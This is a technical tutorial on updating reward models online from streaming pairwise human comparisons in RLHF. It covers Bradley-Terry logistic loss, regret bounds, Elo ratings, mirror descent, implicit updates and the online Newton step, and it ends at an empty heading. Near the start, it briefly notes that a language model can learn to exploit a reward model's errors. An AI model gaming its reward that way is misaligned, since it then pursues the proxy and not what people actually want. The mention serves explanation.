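# Online updating of reward models from streaming pairwise human comparisons

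## What is learned from a stream of comparisons, and how is success measured?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward. Developers train it to give higher rewards to the responses people prefer. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. In the basic method described by Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they let the language model generate responses, score those with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process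 that also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert stresses that the reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, and a language model can learn to exploit its errors.

The preferences usually come as comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the simplest version of RLHF, developers collect all the comparisons first and train the reward model once. Developers have moved away from this. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a loop in which the newest language model produces responses, people compare them, and the developers train new reward models on the old and new comparisons together. They did this because a better language model writes better responses,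 and the old comparisons contain few pairs that good. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that the loop repeats about once a week.

According to *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), the gain from periodic retraining grows as the period shrinks, but training new models from scratch so often becomes onerous. In the limiting case, the reward model changes after every comparison. Large systems rarely go that far because updating a language model takes a lot of computation, which is why *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses large batches. Most of the theory still addresses the one-at-a-time setting.

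### From a score to a probability

Most of that theory assumes a linear reward. Let φ(x, a) be a vector of d numbers, the features, describing response a to prompt x. The reward is

r(x, a) = φ(x, a)·θ

where the reward parameter θ is a vector of d weights. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, get the features by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, so θ takes the place of that layer's weights; in their experiments d is 4,096. They assume that the features have norm (length) at most L, that θ has norm at most B, and that some true parameter θ* within this bound generates people's answers.

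Holding the features fixed is a simplification. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) point out in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, could also adjust its features during reward training.

The Bradley-Terry model relates rewards to people's choices by assuming that the first response wins with probability σ(r1 − r2), where r1 and r2 are the two rewards and σ(w) = 1/(1 + exp(−w)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Real people depart from this model, a problem discussed in a later section. With linear rewards, the gap is z·θ, where z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′) is the first response's features minus the second's. A comparison therefore reduces to the vector z and the label y, which is 1 if the first response won and 0 if the second did.

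The logistic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed answer:

ℓ(θ) = −y log σ(z·θ) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z·θ))

A model that gives the first response 73% pays 0.31 if it wins and 1.31 if it loses. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), and with it most of the terms in the derivative of the loss cancel, leaving the gradient

∇ℓ(θ) = (σ(z·θ) − y) z

The number in brackets is the prediction error, −0.27 or +0.73 in the example, and z is the direction along which that error moves the parameter. All the update rules in the next section start from this expression.

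Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

H(θ) = σ′(z·θ) z zᵀ, with σ′ = σ(1 − σ)

For any vector v, vᵀH(θ)v equals σ′(z·θ)(z·v)². This is never negative, so the loss is convex in θ, and so is any sum of such losses. A descent algorithm therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. But H(θ) has rank one, so the loss from a single comparison curves along z and is flat in the d − 1 directions perpendicular to z. Determining θ requires many comparisons with varied feature differences.

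Training the features as well makes the learning problem non-convex. Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound for non-linear rewards, but it contains a term that does not shrink with more data, and they leave open how to remove it.

Comparisons identify the reward only up to a shift that may depend on the prompt, no matter how many are collected (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024, *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*). Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because the 10 cancels in the difference. So a reward of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another does not mean that people like the first response more. Mei and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the average reward over a reference distribution of prompts and responses to be zero, while Zhu and colleagues require the entries of θ to sum to zero. Either convention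 is harmless, since choosing among responses to one prompt uses only differences in reward. Comparisons can identify the size of those differences, because a 73% win rate and a 95% win rate imply different gaps.

### The order of events, and the cost of refitting

In round t of the stream, four things happen in a fixed order.

1. A prompt and two responses arrive, which gives the feature difference z_t.
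2. The current parameter θ_t gives a prediction, σ(z_t·θ_t).
3. The person answers, which gives y_t.
4. The parameter moves from θ_t to θ_{t+1}.

The learner predicts each answer before seeing it, so the loss in round t is always a loss on unseen data. The protocol doesn't specify where the pairs come from. Someone else may supply them, or the learner may choose them. Letting the learner choose changes the problem enough to need its own section.

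The obvious way to carry out step 4 is to store every comparison and refit θ each round by minimising the total logistic loss over all of them. This maximum-likelihood estimate has no closed formula, so it has to be approximated iteratively. Li and colleagues calculate that reaching accuracy ε takes about log(1/ε) steps, each of which evaluates a gradient for all t stored comparisons. Since ε should be about 1/t to keep the numerical error small relative to the statistical error, refitting at round t takes about t log t operations and storage of order t. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2022), in *Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, raise the same problem for a related setting, in which a learner picks one action at a time and observes success or failure. The refitted estimate there needs at least one full pass over the data every round.

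For T = 30,000 comparisons, ignoring constants, the last refit alone takes about 300,000 gradient evaluations, and refitting after every comparison takes about 4.4 billion in total. A one-pass update, which uses each comparison once and then discards it, takes 30,000. A developer who needs the reward model only at the end can refit once, which takes about T log T evaluations, or log T per comparison. This is little computation, so the case for one-pass updates depends on needing a current model throughout or being unable to keep the data.

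### Three ways to keep score

Parameter error is the distance between θ_t and the true parameter θ*. Theorists rarely use the ordinary distance, because the data may contain no information about some directions. A common choice weights each direction by how much the comparisons have covered it:

√( average of (z_i·(θ_t − θ*))² over the comparisons so far )

This is the typical error in the model's reward gaps on pairs like those it has seen.

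Prediction regret compares the stream of predictions with the best that any single parameter could have done in hindsight:

Σ_t ℓ_t(θ_t) − min_θ Σ_t ℓ_t(θ)

where ℓ_t is the loss on comparison t and the minimum runs over parameters of norm at most B. The definition involves no θ*, so it makes sense even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

Decision regret measures lost true reward. For each round, Li and colleagues add the true reward of the best available response minus the average true reward of the two responses shown. They count both because a user has to read both. If only one counted, a learner could show one good response and experiment with the other without adding to its regret. If the pairs are chosen some other way, the sum no longer reflects the model's choices. Zhu and colleagues instead consider the true reward lost, after training, by always picking the response that the model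 scores highest.

A model can do well by one measure and badly by another, as an example from one of Zhu and colleagues' proofs shows. The example has one prompt with four responses, and the true parameter is (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Suppose a model's parameter is (1, 0.1, −1.1) instead.

| Response | Features | True reward | Model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| a2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.0 |
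| a3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose the stream contains 999 comparisons of a1 with a2 and one comparison of a2 with a3. On the 999, the model's prediction is exactly right because its parameter and the true parameter both give a gap of 0.1. On the remaining comparison, its loss is 1 higher or lower than that of the true parameter, depending on the answer. The prediction regret is therefore tiny, typically below 2 on a total loss of about 690. The weighted parameter error is also small, about 0.06. Yet the model ranks a1 highest, and showing a1 instead of a4 loses one unit of true reward each time. The unweighted distance between the two parameters is 2.8, which would reveal the problem, but the stream contains almost no information that could reduce it.

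Refitting does not solve this problem. Response a2 is worse than a3 but beats it with probability 27%, and when it does, the refitted model has a positive first weight and ranks a1 or a2 above a4. Zhu and colleagues show that if every added comparison is between a1 and a2, the expected loss from following the refitted model stays at 0.1 or more, however long the stream grows. Their remedy, called pessimism, is to subtract from each response's score an allowance for how poorly the data cover it. In this example the loss then shrinks like 1/√T. The example is deliberately lopsided, and real data should cause less trouble, but it shows that a low prediction loss does not guarantee good choices.

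The opposite failure is easier to produce. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 0.5, so the better one wins 62% of the time, but a model estimates the gap at 5. The model ranks the two correctly, so showing its top choice still gives users the better response. But it predicts a 99.3% win rate, so its loss is about 5 each time the worse response wins, which happens in 38% of comparisons. Its average loss exceeds the best achievable by about 1.2 per comparison, so its prediction regret passes 1,200 after 1,000 comparisons.

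### How flat the logistic curve can get

Nearly every guarantee for these methods also includes the non-linearity coefficient κ, the largest value of 1/σ′(z·θ) over all allowed parameters and all pairs of responses. It measures how little information a comparison can provide. κ is large when reward gaps can fall on the flat parts of the logistic curve, where even very different gaps produce nearly identical win rates.

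Its size follows from a short calculation. The inverse slope is 1/σ′(w) = 2 + exp(w) + exp(−w), which grows as w moves away from zero in either direction. Each reward lies between −BL and BL, so a gap between two rewards can reach 2BL, and

κ ≤ 2 + exp(2BL) + exp(−2BL)

(Zhu and colleagues print BL in place of 2BL in one of their lemmas, but the proof uses 2BL, as a difference of two rewards requires.)

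| BL | Largest reward gap | Win rate at that gap | Bound on κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | about 9.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.75% | about 405 |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% | about 22,000 |

In the last row, the weaker response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. Until that happens, the data provide little evidence of whether the gap is 10 or 12.

Whether a guarantee contains κ, √κ or neither can therefore matter more than its dependence on T. At BL = 5, replacing κ with √κ shrinks a bound by a factor of almost 150. Much of the recent theory is aimed at reducing the dependence on κ, and *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) is named after the problem, where R_max is the largest reward. Faury and colleagues note that κ is typically very large even in reasonable configurations. But κ is a worst case over every allowed parameter and every possible pair. Two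 evenly matched responses have an inverse slope of 4 whatever B and L are, so a stream made up mostly of such pairs can be far more informative than its κ suggests.

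## How does one comparison change the reward parameter?

Online gradient descent takes the gradient of the newest loss, (σ(z·θ) − y) z, and moves the parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

θ_{t+1} = Π[ θ_t + η (y_t − p_t) z_t ], with p_t = σ(z_t·θ_t)

The developer chooses the step size η, which is a positive number. The difference y_t − p_t, called the surprise here, is the prediction error with its sign reversed. The parameter always moves along z. When the model gives a result a 73% probability, the opposite result moves the parameter almost three times as far as the expected one would.

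Π projects the parameter onto the allowed set, here all vectors of norm at most B. It leaves θ unchanged if the step ends inside that set. Otherwise, it moves θ to the nearest allowed point, which lies on the straight line back to the origin, by multiplying θ by B/‖θ‖. This shrinks every reward by the same factor, so the ranking of the responses stays the same and all the predicted win rates move towards 50%.

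Before any projection, the reward gap z·θ of the pair changes by η(y − p)‖z‖², so the update always raises the model's probability of the observed outcome. The update also changes the rewards of responses that nobody compared, adding η(y − p)(z·φ) to the reward of a response with features φ. If the winner was the more detailed response and one of the features tracks detail, detailed responses to other prompts gain reward too, which is how a reward model generalises. Incidental features generalise in the same way, so if the winner also happened to use bullet points, responses with bullet points gain reward until later comparisons correct the mistake.

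An update goes through the d weights twice, once to compute p and once to move θ. *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2022) uses such updates to find the best player in a game. It starts from a maximum-likelihood fit to a first batch of games and projects into a ball around that fit instead of around zero. It also adds up the gradients of a batch before each move, because the total loss on a large enough batch curves in all the relevant directions.

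### Three updates worked by hand

This example uses two features, starts at θ = (0, 0) and sets η = 0.5. Projection has no effect for any B above 0.4. The first pair has z = (1, −0.5), and the first response wins. The model assigned that outcome a probability of 50%, so the surprise is 0.5, and θ moves by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 times z. A second pair follows, and then the first pair is compared again with the opposite result.

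| Round | z | y | Gap before | p | Surprise | New θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.25, −0.125) |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | (0.125, −0.375) |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | 0 | 0.3125 | 0.577 | −0.577 | (−0.164, −0.231) |

The two feature differences are perpendicular, since their dot product is 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. Round 2 therefore changes both weights but leaves the first pair's reward gap at 0.3125. With real features the dot product is rarely zero, so each comparison also changes the predictions for many other pairs.

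After round 3, the gap of the first pair is −0.048, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 48.8%, although each response has won once. The second answer moved the gap slightly more than the first because it was more surprising. The same two answers in the opposite order would have left the prediction at 51.2%. Refitting gives exactly 50% in either order.

For the second pair, the difference goes the other way. The first response lost the pair's only comparison, and the updated model gives it a 42% chance of winning. Refitting maximizes the likelihood of that one result, so it pushes the gap down until the norm of θ reaches B. With B = 3, the refitted model gives the first response a 3% chance. Developers who refit usually add a penalty on large weights to prevent this, and a small step size has a similar effect without a penalty.

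### Elo ratings

Chess organisations have used this update since the 1960s. In the rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess, each player has a rating R, and after a game between players i and j the ratings change by

R_i ← R_i + K(y − p) and R_j ← R_j − K(y − p)

where y is 1 if i won, p is the predicted probability of that, and K is a constant. To get this rule from online gradient descent, give every player a feature of its own. Player i's feature vector then has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so θ is simply the list of ratings. The feature difference has a 1 for player i and a −1 for player j, z·θ is the difference in ratings, and the gradient step changes only those two entries.

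Elo did not derive his update rule from the likelihood of a game. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (Király and Qian, 2017) quotes him as writing that "the logic of the equation is evident without algebraic demonstration". The paper differentiates the likelihood of one game, gets y − p, and concludes that K is the step size of a gradient method.

Comparing K with η takes a change of units, because chess uses powers of 10 and a scale of 400:

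p = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

Since 10^x = exp(x ln 10), this is the logistic function of the rating difference divided by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, the conversion that Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019) give in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*. Setting θ = R/173.7 and dividing the update by the same number gives

η = K/173.7

so K = 32 corresponds to η ≈ 0.184. When two equally rated players meet, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16, and the winner's predicted chance in a rematch rises from 50% to 54.6%. If one player is 400 points ahead, the prediction is 91%. The favourite then gains 3 points for winning and loses 29 for losing.

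The conversion also shows that the effect of a step size depends on the scale of the features. Gradient descent on ratings in chess points needs a step size of about 5,560 to reproduce K = 32, because the gradient shrinks by a factor of 173.7 while the ratings grow by the same factor. In general, multiplying all features by c has the same effect on the predictions as multiplying η by c². A developer who copies η from another reward model without checking the norm of the features may therefore get a very different update.

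Summing the update rule over a player's games shows that the total change in the rating equals K times the difference between the number of wins and the sum of the predicted win probabilities. With K = 32, a player who has gained 320 points has won ten more games than predicted. If that took 1,000 games, the predictions were too low by one percentage point on average.

Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) build on this in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*. They prove that, with a constant step size, every player's average predicted and actual win rates agree in the long run, even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. They illustrate this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The guarantee covers only averages, and they also show that a method whose average bias vanishes can still predict worse than a fixed parameter.

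With general features, the corresponding identity is that the surprises, each multiplied by its z, add up to (θ_{T+1} − θ_1)/η, as long as projection never changes an update. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) cap the ratings in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* because their proof needs it, but they note that rating systems seldom do this in practice. In their experiments, the ratings stay bounded without a cap if the step size is small enough. Elo also needs no extra rule to fix the zero point. One player gains what the other loses, so ratings that start at zero always sum to zero, which is the convention that Zhu and colleagues impose on θ.

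Elo handles a draw by setting y = ½, and the same can be done when a person calls two responses equally good. The surprise is then ½ − p, which moves the two rewards closer together. Szczecinski and Djebbi identified the model of draws that makes this a proper likelihood gradient. In this model, a win has probability p², a loss (1 − p)² and a draw 2p(1 − p), so evenly matched responses tie half of the time. Here p is the expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, and the probability of an outright win is lower.

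Elo has no way to score an item that has not appeared in a comparison. This matters little for ranking language models. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) uses a Chatbot Arena dataset with 129 models and about 1.5 million comparisons, so the average model appears in some 23,000 of them. A typical response in a reward-training dataset appears in one comparison or a handful. A reward model with a separate weight for each response would therefore learn almost nothing, which is why reward models use features that many responses share.

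### Other ways to stay close to the old parameter

The gradient step is also the solution of a small optimisation problem. Writing g for the gradient ∇ℓ_t(θ_t),

θ_{t+1} = the allowed θ that minimises η g·θ + ½‖θ − θ_t‖²

The new parameter minimises ηg·θ + ½‖θ − θ_t‖², where g is the gradient of the newest loss at θ_t. The first term is η times the linear approximation of that loss at θ_t, without its constant, and it decreases as θ moves against the gradient. The second term penalises distance from the old parameter. If θ is unbounded, setting the derivative to zero gives ηg + θ − θ_t = 0, so the minimiser is the plain gradient step θ_t − ηg. If θ is bounded, completing the square shows that the objective equals half the squared distance from θ to θ_t − ηg, plus a constant. The minimiser is therefore the projection of the plain gradient step onto the allowed set, which is the allowed point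 closest to it.

Squared distance is only one possible penalty. *The Information Geometry of Mirror Descent* (2013) credits Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin with replacing it by other measures of closeness, which gives the family of methods called mirror descent. The usual choice is a Bregman divergence. Take a convex, differentiable function ψ and define

D(u, v) = ψ(u) − ψ(v) − ∇ψ(v)·(u − v)

This is the height of ψ at u above its tangent at v. It is zero when u = v and never negative, but D(u, v) and D(v, u) usually differ, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. Online mirror descent then chooses

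θ_{t+1} = the allowed θ that minimises η g·θ + D(θ, θ_t)

Ignoring the bound again and setting the derivative to zero gives

∇ψ(θ_{t+1}) = ∇ψ(θ_t) − η g

which explains the name. The gradient ∇ψ maps the parameter to a second, "mirror" space. The algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step there and maps the result back. If the result falls outside the allowed set, a projection follows that uses the same divergence, as *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) sets out.

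For ψ(θ) = ½‖θ‖², the divergence is ½‖u‖² − ½‖v‖² − v·(u − v), which simplifies to ½‖u − v‖². The mirror map leaves θ unchanged, so the update is online gradient descent. The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) presents nearly all of the field's algorithms as versions of mirror descent or of a close relative that uses the sum of all past gradients.

### Mixing known components

Suppose a developer already has separate scorers for qualities such as accuracy, tone and brevity, and wants to use comparisons to set how much each counts. The features are now the scorers' outputs, and the entries of θ are their weights, which are nonnegative and sum to 1, so θ lies in the probability simplex. The natural ψ here is the negative entropy, Σ θ_i log θ_i, whose Bregman divergence on the simplex is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ u_i log(u_i/v_i).

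To derive the update, minimise η g·θ plus this divergence subject to the shares summing to 1. At the minimum, η g_i + log(θ_i/θ_{t,i}) must have the same value for every component i. Each new share is therefore proportional to θ_{t,i} exp(−η g_i). Putting in the gradient of the logistic loss gives

θ_{t+1,i} = θ_{t,i} exp(η (y_t − p_t) z_{t,i}) / N

where N is the number that makes the new shares sum to 1. This is the exponentiated gradient update. The exponentials are positive, so no share can turn negative, and dividing by N does the work of projection.

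If two components have shares (0.5, 0.5), η = 0.5, and the comparison is the first pair from above, with z = (1, −0.5), then the gap is 0.25 and the predicted probability that the first response wins is 56.2%. It does win, so the surprise is 1 − 0.562 = 0.438. The update multiplies the first share by exp(0.219) = 1.245 and the second by exp(−0.109) = 0.896. Dividing both results by their total gives new shares of about 0.581 and 0.419.

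From the same start, gradient descent with projection onto the simplex would have moved the shares to 0.664 and 0.336. The entropic update moves them about half as far because it changes each share roughly in proportion to its current size, and both shares are one half. The difference is much larger when a component has a small share. From shares (0.01, 0.99), the same comparison raises the first share to 0.016 under the entropic update and to 0.24 under projected gradient descent.

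That slowness can help or hurt, depending on the stream. One noisy answer can't give a large share to a component whose share many comparisons have reduced, but a component that becomes important late takes a long time to recover. A share of exactly zero stays at zero. *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* (2019) mixes in a small equal share of every component at each round, which keeps all the shares away from zero.

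That work also gives the usual reason for choosing entropy. On a simplex with d components, the constants in its guarantee grow in proportion to d under squared distance, but only with the logarithm of d under the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The difference hardly matters with two or three scorers, but it could matter a great deal with thousands of candidate components, most of them useless.

The simplex constrains the size of the reward as well as the mix of components. A weighted average lies between its smallest and largest terms, so for z = (1, −0.5) the predicted win rate must be between 38% and 73% for any choice of shares. If people prefer the first response 95% of the time, no mixture of the two scorers can predict that. The developer therefore has to multiply all the component scores by a suitable factor beforehand. A component that might count against a response needs a second entry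 with its sign reversed, because shares cannot be negative.

So the two geometries correspond to different assumptions about θ. Squared distance treats all directions alike, so rotating the feature space rotates every update with it and leaves the predictions unchanged. This suits features from the last layer of a language model, where a single coordinate usually has no meaning of its own and its weight is as likely to be negative as positive. The updates still depend on the features' units. Recording length in characters instead of thousands of characters makes the length feature's contribution to each change in the gap a million times larger.

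Measuring closeness by entropy assumes that each individual weight is a non-negative share of a known total and that the relative change in a share matters more than the absolute change. A third approach, covered in a later section, derives the measure of closeness from the comparisons themselves, so that the parameter moves less in directions the data have already determined well.

### Using the newest loss exactly

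All the updates so far replace the newest loss with its tangent at the old parameter. The alternative is to keep the loss as it is:

θ_{t+1} = the allowed θ that minimises η ℓ_t(θ) + ½‖θ − θ_t‖²

Optimisers know this as a proximal step, and *Online Saddle Point Problem and Online Convex-Concave Optimization* (2023) traces it to work by Jean-Jacques Moreau in 1965. In online learning it is called the implicit update. As long as the bound B plays no part, setting the derivative to zero gives

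θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η (y_t − σ(z_t·θ_{t+1})) z_t

The only difference from online gradient descent is that the surprise uses the new parameter instead of the old one. But the new parameter now stands on both sides, so the formula defines it only implicitly. This sounds expensive and is not. The parameter still moves along z, so the one unknown is the new gap u, which satisfies

u = z_t·θ_t + η‖z_t‖² (y_t − σ(u))

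The solution lies between the old gap and the gap the linearised update would give, so bisection finds it in a few rounds, whatever the dimension d.

For the first worked comparison, with θ = (0, 0) and ‖z‖² = 1.25, the two updates compare as follows.

| η | Linearised: new gap | Predicted win rate | Implicit: new gap | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 57.7% | 0.27 | 56.7% |
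| 4 | 2.5 | 92.4% | 1.18 | 76.5% |
| 20 | 12.5 | 99.9996% | 2.29 | 90.8% |
| 100 | 62.5 | almost exactly 100% | 3.54 | 97.2% |

At η = 0.5 the linearised and implicit updates give nearly the same result, but at η = 20 the linearised update makes the model almost certain after a single answer. It moves too far because it follows the tangent to the loss instead of the loss itself. At a gap of zero the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69, and its tangent falls by 0.5 for each unit of gap. The tangent is negative beyond a gap of 1.39 and reaches −5.6 at 12.5, while the true loss is never negative. The implicit update uses the true loss and stops where the improvement no longer justifies moving further, so its gap grows only about as fast as the logarithm of η.

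Suppose that η = 20 and the same pair comes back, but this time the other response wins. The linearised model has a loss of 12.5 and swings to a gap of −12.5, so it is as certain as before, but in the opposite direction. The implicit model has a loss of 2.4, and its probability for the earlier winner falls from 91% to 16%. That is still a large swing, and no sensible developer would want η = 20 here, but the model can recover from it.

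*A Unified View of Regularized Dual Averaging and Mirror Descent* (McMahan, 2010) gives a simpler example, in which the loss is ½(x − 3)² and the current value is x = 2. A gradient step with η = 5 moves x to 7, past the optimum at 3, and raises the loss from 0.5 to 8. The implicit step moves x to 2.83, and it never passes 3, however large η is. A single comparison has no such optimum to overshoot, because the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap grows. In a reward model, a large linearised step instead causes overconfidence, which does harm only when a contrary answer arrives.

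McMahan also cites experiments by Brian Kulis and Peter Bartlett in which implicit updates performed better than linearised ones, or nearly as well, and were less sensitive to the scale of the data. This lower sensitivity is attractive for reward models because η‖z‖² sets the effective step, and the norm of z can vary a lot from pair to pair. A step size that is modest for most pairs can therefore be large for the few whose features differ most.

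The effective step can also be large when one comparison stands for several. If eight people give the same answer about the same pair, a developer might process the pair once with weight 8, which is the same as multiplying η by 8. For the first worked comparison, eight separate gradient updates with η = 0.5 raise the predicted win rate from 50% to 83%, because the surprise shrinks after each one. A single linearised update with weight 8 applies the initial surprise eight times and reaches 92%. The implicit update reaches 76%, a more conservative result than that of the eight separate updates.

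## How far can the updates fall behind the best fixed reward parameter?

The prediction regret of online gradient descent grows at most in proportion to √T, so the average loss per comparison approaches that of the best fixed parameter. Hazan's textbook, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), credits the algorithm and its analysis to Martin Zinkevich, who published them in 2003.

### The square-root bound

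Let u be the best fixed parameter and g_t the gradient of the newest loss at θ_t. A convex function lies above its tangents, so

ℓ_t(θ_t) − ℓ_t(u) ≤ g_t·(θ_t − u)

The next step tracks the distance to u. Before projection, expanding the square gives

‖θ_t − ηg_t − u‖² = ‖θ_t − u‖² − 2η g_t·(θ_t − u) + η²‖g_t‖²

Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it, and u is inside. Therefore

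g_t·(θ_t − u) ≤ (‖θ_t − u‖² − ‖θ_{t+1} − u‖²)/(2η) + (η/2)‖g_t‖²

If the model loses a lot more than u in some round, the update must bring θ a lot closer to u, apart from the small last term. That can't happen very often, because the distance was limited to begin with. Summing over the rounds makes this precise. The distances cancel in pairs, leaving

regret ≤ ‖θ_1 − u‖²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ_t ‖g_t‖²

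The gradient is the prediction error times z. The error is below 1 in absolute value and z has norm at most 2L, so the gradient has norm at most 2L. If the updates start at zero, the initial distance to u is at most B, and the bound becomes B²/(2η) + 2ηL²T. The first term comes from starting away from u and grows as the step size η shrinks, while the second comes from reacting to each single answer and grows with η. Setting η = B/(2L√T) makes the two terms equal, and the regret is then at most 2BL√T.

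This step size requires knowing T in advance. A developer who doesn't know T can use η_t = B/(L√t) instead. The same argument then gives the textbook bound of 3/2 times the largest gradient norm, times the diameter of the allowed set, times √T. Here that is 1.5 × 2L × 2B × √T = 6BL√T, three times the previous bound.

The average regret is at most 6BL/√T. With T = 10,000 comparisons, this is 0.06 per comparison if BL = 1 and 0.30 if BL = 5. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693 on every comparison, so its average regret is at most 0.693. The bound is therefore informative only when T exceeds about 75(BL)², which is about 1,900 comparisons at BL = 5.

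The proof uses only convexity, bounded gradients and the projection. It doesn't assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the answers are random, or that the pairs come from a fixed distribution. Suppose a malicious annotator sees every prediction and always gives the answer that the model considered less likely. The model's average loss is then at least 0.693. The bound still holds, so at BL = 1 and T = 10,000 every fixed parameter must have an average loss of at least 0.633 on the same answers. The annotator can only keep the model's loss this high by giving answers that no single parameter fits well. Tang and colleagues use this property to explain Elo's performance on real rating data, which a later section covers.

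### When entropy reduces the dependence on dimension

The proof for online mirror descent is almost the same, but uses the Bregman divergence instead of half the squared distance. In the earlier example of mixing known scorers, the weights are shares that sum to 1. If all d shares start equal, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from any target mixture to the starting point is at most log d, which replaces the B²/2 in the first term.

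The second term changes too. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is at least half the square of the total absolute change in the shares. A change of total size s alters the linearised loss by at most s times the largest entry of the gradient. So the relevant size of a gradient is its largest entry, and the regret is at most

log d/η + ηTM²/2

where M is the largest difference between two responses on any one scorer. The best η gives M√(2T log d).

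For gradient descent on the same shares, the relevant size is the ordinary norm, which can reach M√d when all the scorers disagree strongly at once. This gives a bound of M√(dT). The two bounds are close with three scorers (1.5M√T and 1.7M√T) but far apart with 1,000 (3.7M√T and 32M√T).

Entropy helps when many features differ between the two responses but only a few of them matter. It does worse when each comparison involves few features but all the weights matter, as with Elo ratings, where each game involves two players and every player needs a rating. If the weights and the feature differences are both spread evenly over all coordinates, the two bounds agree up to a logarithmic factor. Features from the last layer of a language model are probably closest to this case, so there is little reason to expect entropy to help there.

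### Using the curvature of the loss

The square-root bound comes from replacing each loss by its tangent, which ignores curvature. If every loss curved strongly in all directions, gradient descent with smaller steps would have regret of order log T. The logistic loss of one comparison curves only along z, which is also the direction of its gradient. Exp-concavity is a weaker condition that requires curvature only along the gradient. A loss ℓ is α-exp-concave if exp(−αℓ(θ)) is a concave function of θ. For twice-differentiable losses, this is equivalent to H(θ) − α∇ℓ(θ)∇ℓ(θ)ᵀ having no negative eigenvalue.

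For the logistic loss, both matrices are multiples of zzᵀ. Suppose the first response wins and the model gave it probability p. The condition is then

p(1 − p) ≥ α(1 − p)²

so α can be as large as p/(1 − p), the odds that the model gave to the observed answer. A prediction of 50% allows α = 1, and a confident mistake allows only a tiny α. Since a single α has to work for every allowed parameter and every pair, it must be exp(−2BL). Its inverse is almost the same as the earlier bound on κ, so a flat logistic curve causes the same trouble here.

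The online Newton step, which Elad Hazan, Amit Agarwal and Satyen Kale published in 2007, makes use of this curvature. It stores a d × d matrix A, which starts as a multiple of the identity, and updates it together with the parameter:

A_t = A_{t−1} + g_t g_tᵀ

θ_{t+1} = Π[ θ_t − (1/γ) A_t⁻¹ g_t ]

Here γ is half the smaller of α and 1/(16BL), and Π projects in the local norm that A_t defines. A_t is large along directions that have had many large gradients, so the parameter moves less along them.

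The proof again tracks the distance to u, now in this local norm. Exp-concavity gives a better lower bound on the loss than the tangent, with an additional term (γ/2)(g_t·(u − θ_t))². The local norm changes from round to round, which adds an error to the sum of distances, and the additional term cancels exactly that error. What remains is a constant plus the sum of g_tᵀA_t⁻¹g_t, divided by 2γ. In one dimension with gradients of size 1, A_t is roughly t, so this is the sum of 1/t, or about log T. In d dimensions it is at most d log T. The textbook's final bound, with the constants for linear rewards, is

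regret ≤ 5(exp(2BL) + 4BL) d log T

For large T this bound is far below 6BL√T, but its constant grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The table gives the approximate number of comparisons at which the Newton bound becomes smaller.

| BL | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 1.9 million | 1.2 trillion |
| 3 | 14 million | 540 million | 250 trillion |
| 5 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

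These figures compare two upper bounds, and both can be loose, so the Newton step may well start predicting better much earlier. But they give no theoretical reason to choose it for a reward model with thousands of features. The Newton step also takes more memory and computation. For d = 4,096, the matrix A has 16.8 million entries, and each update takes about d² operations even with a standard formula that avoids inverting A from scratch. The projection can take more operations than that.

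### A limit for methods that use one parameter at a time

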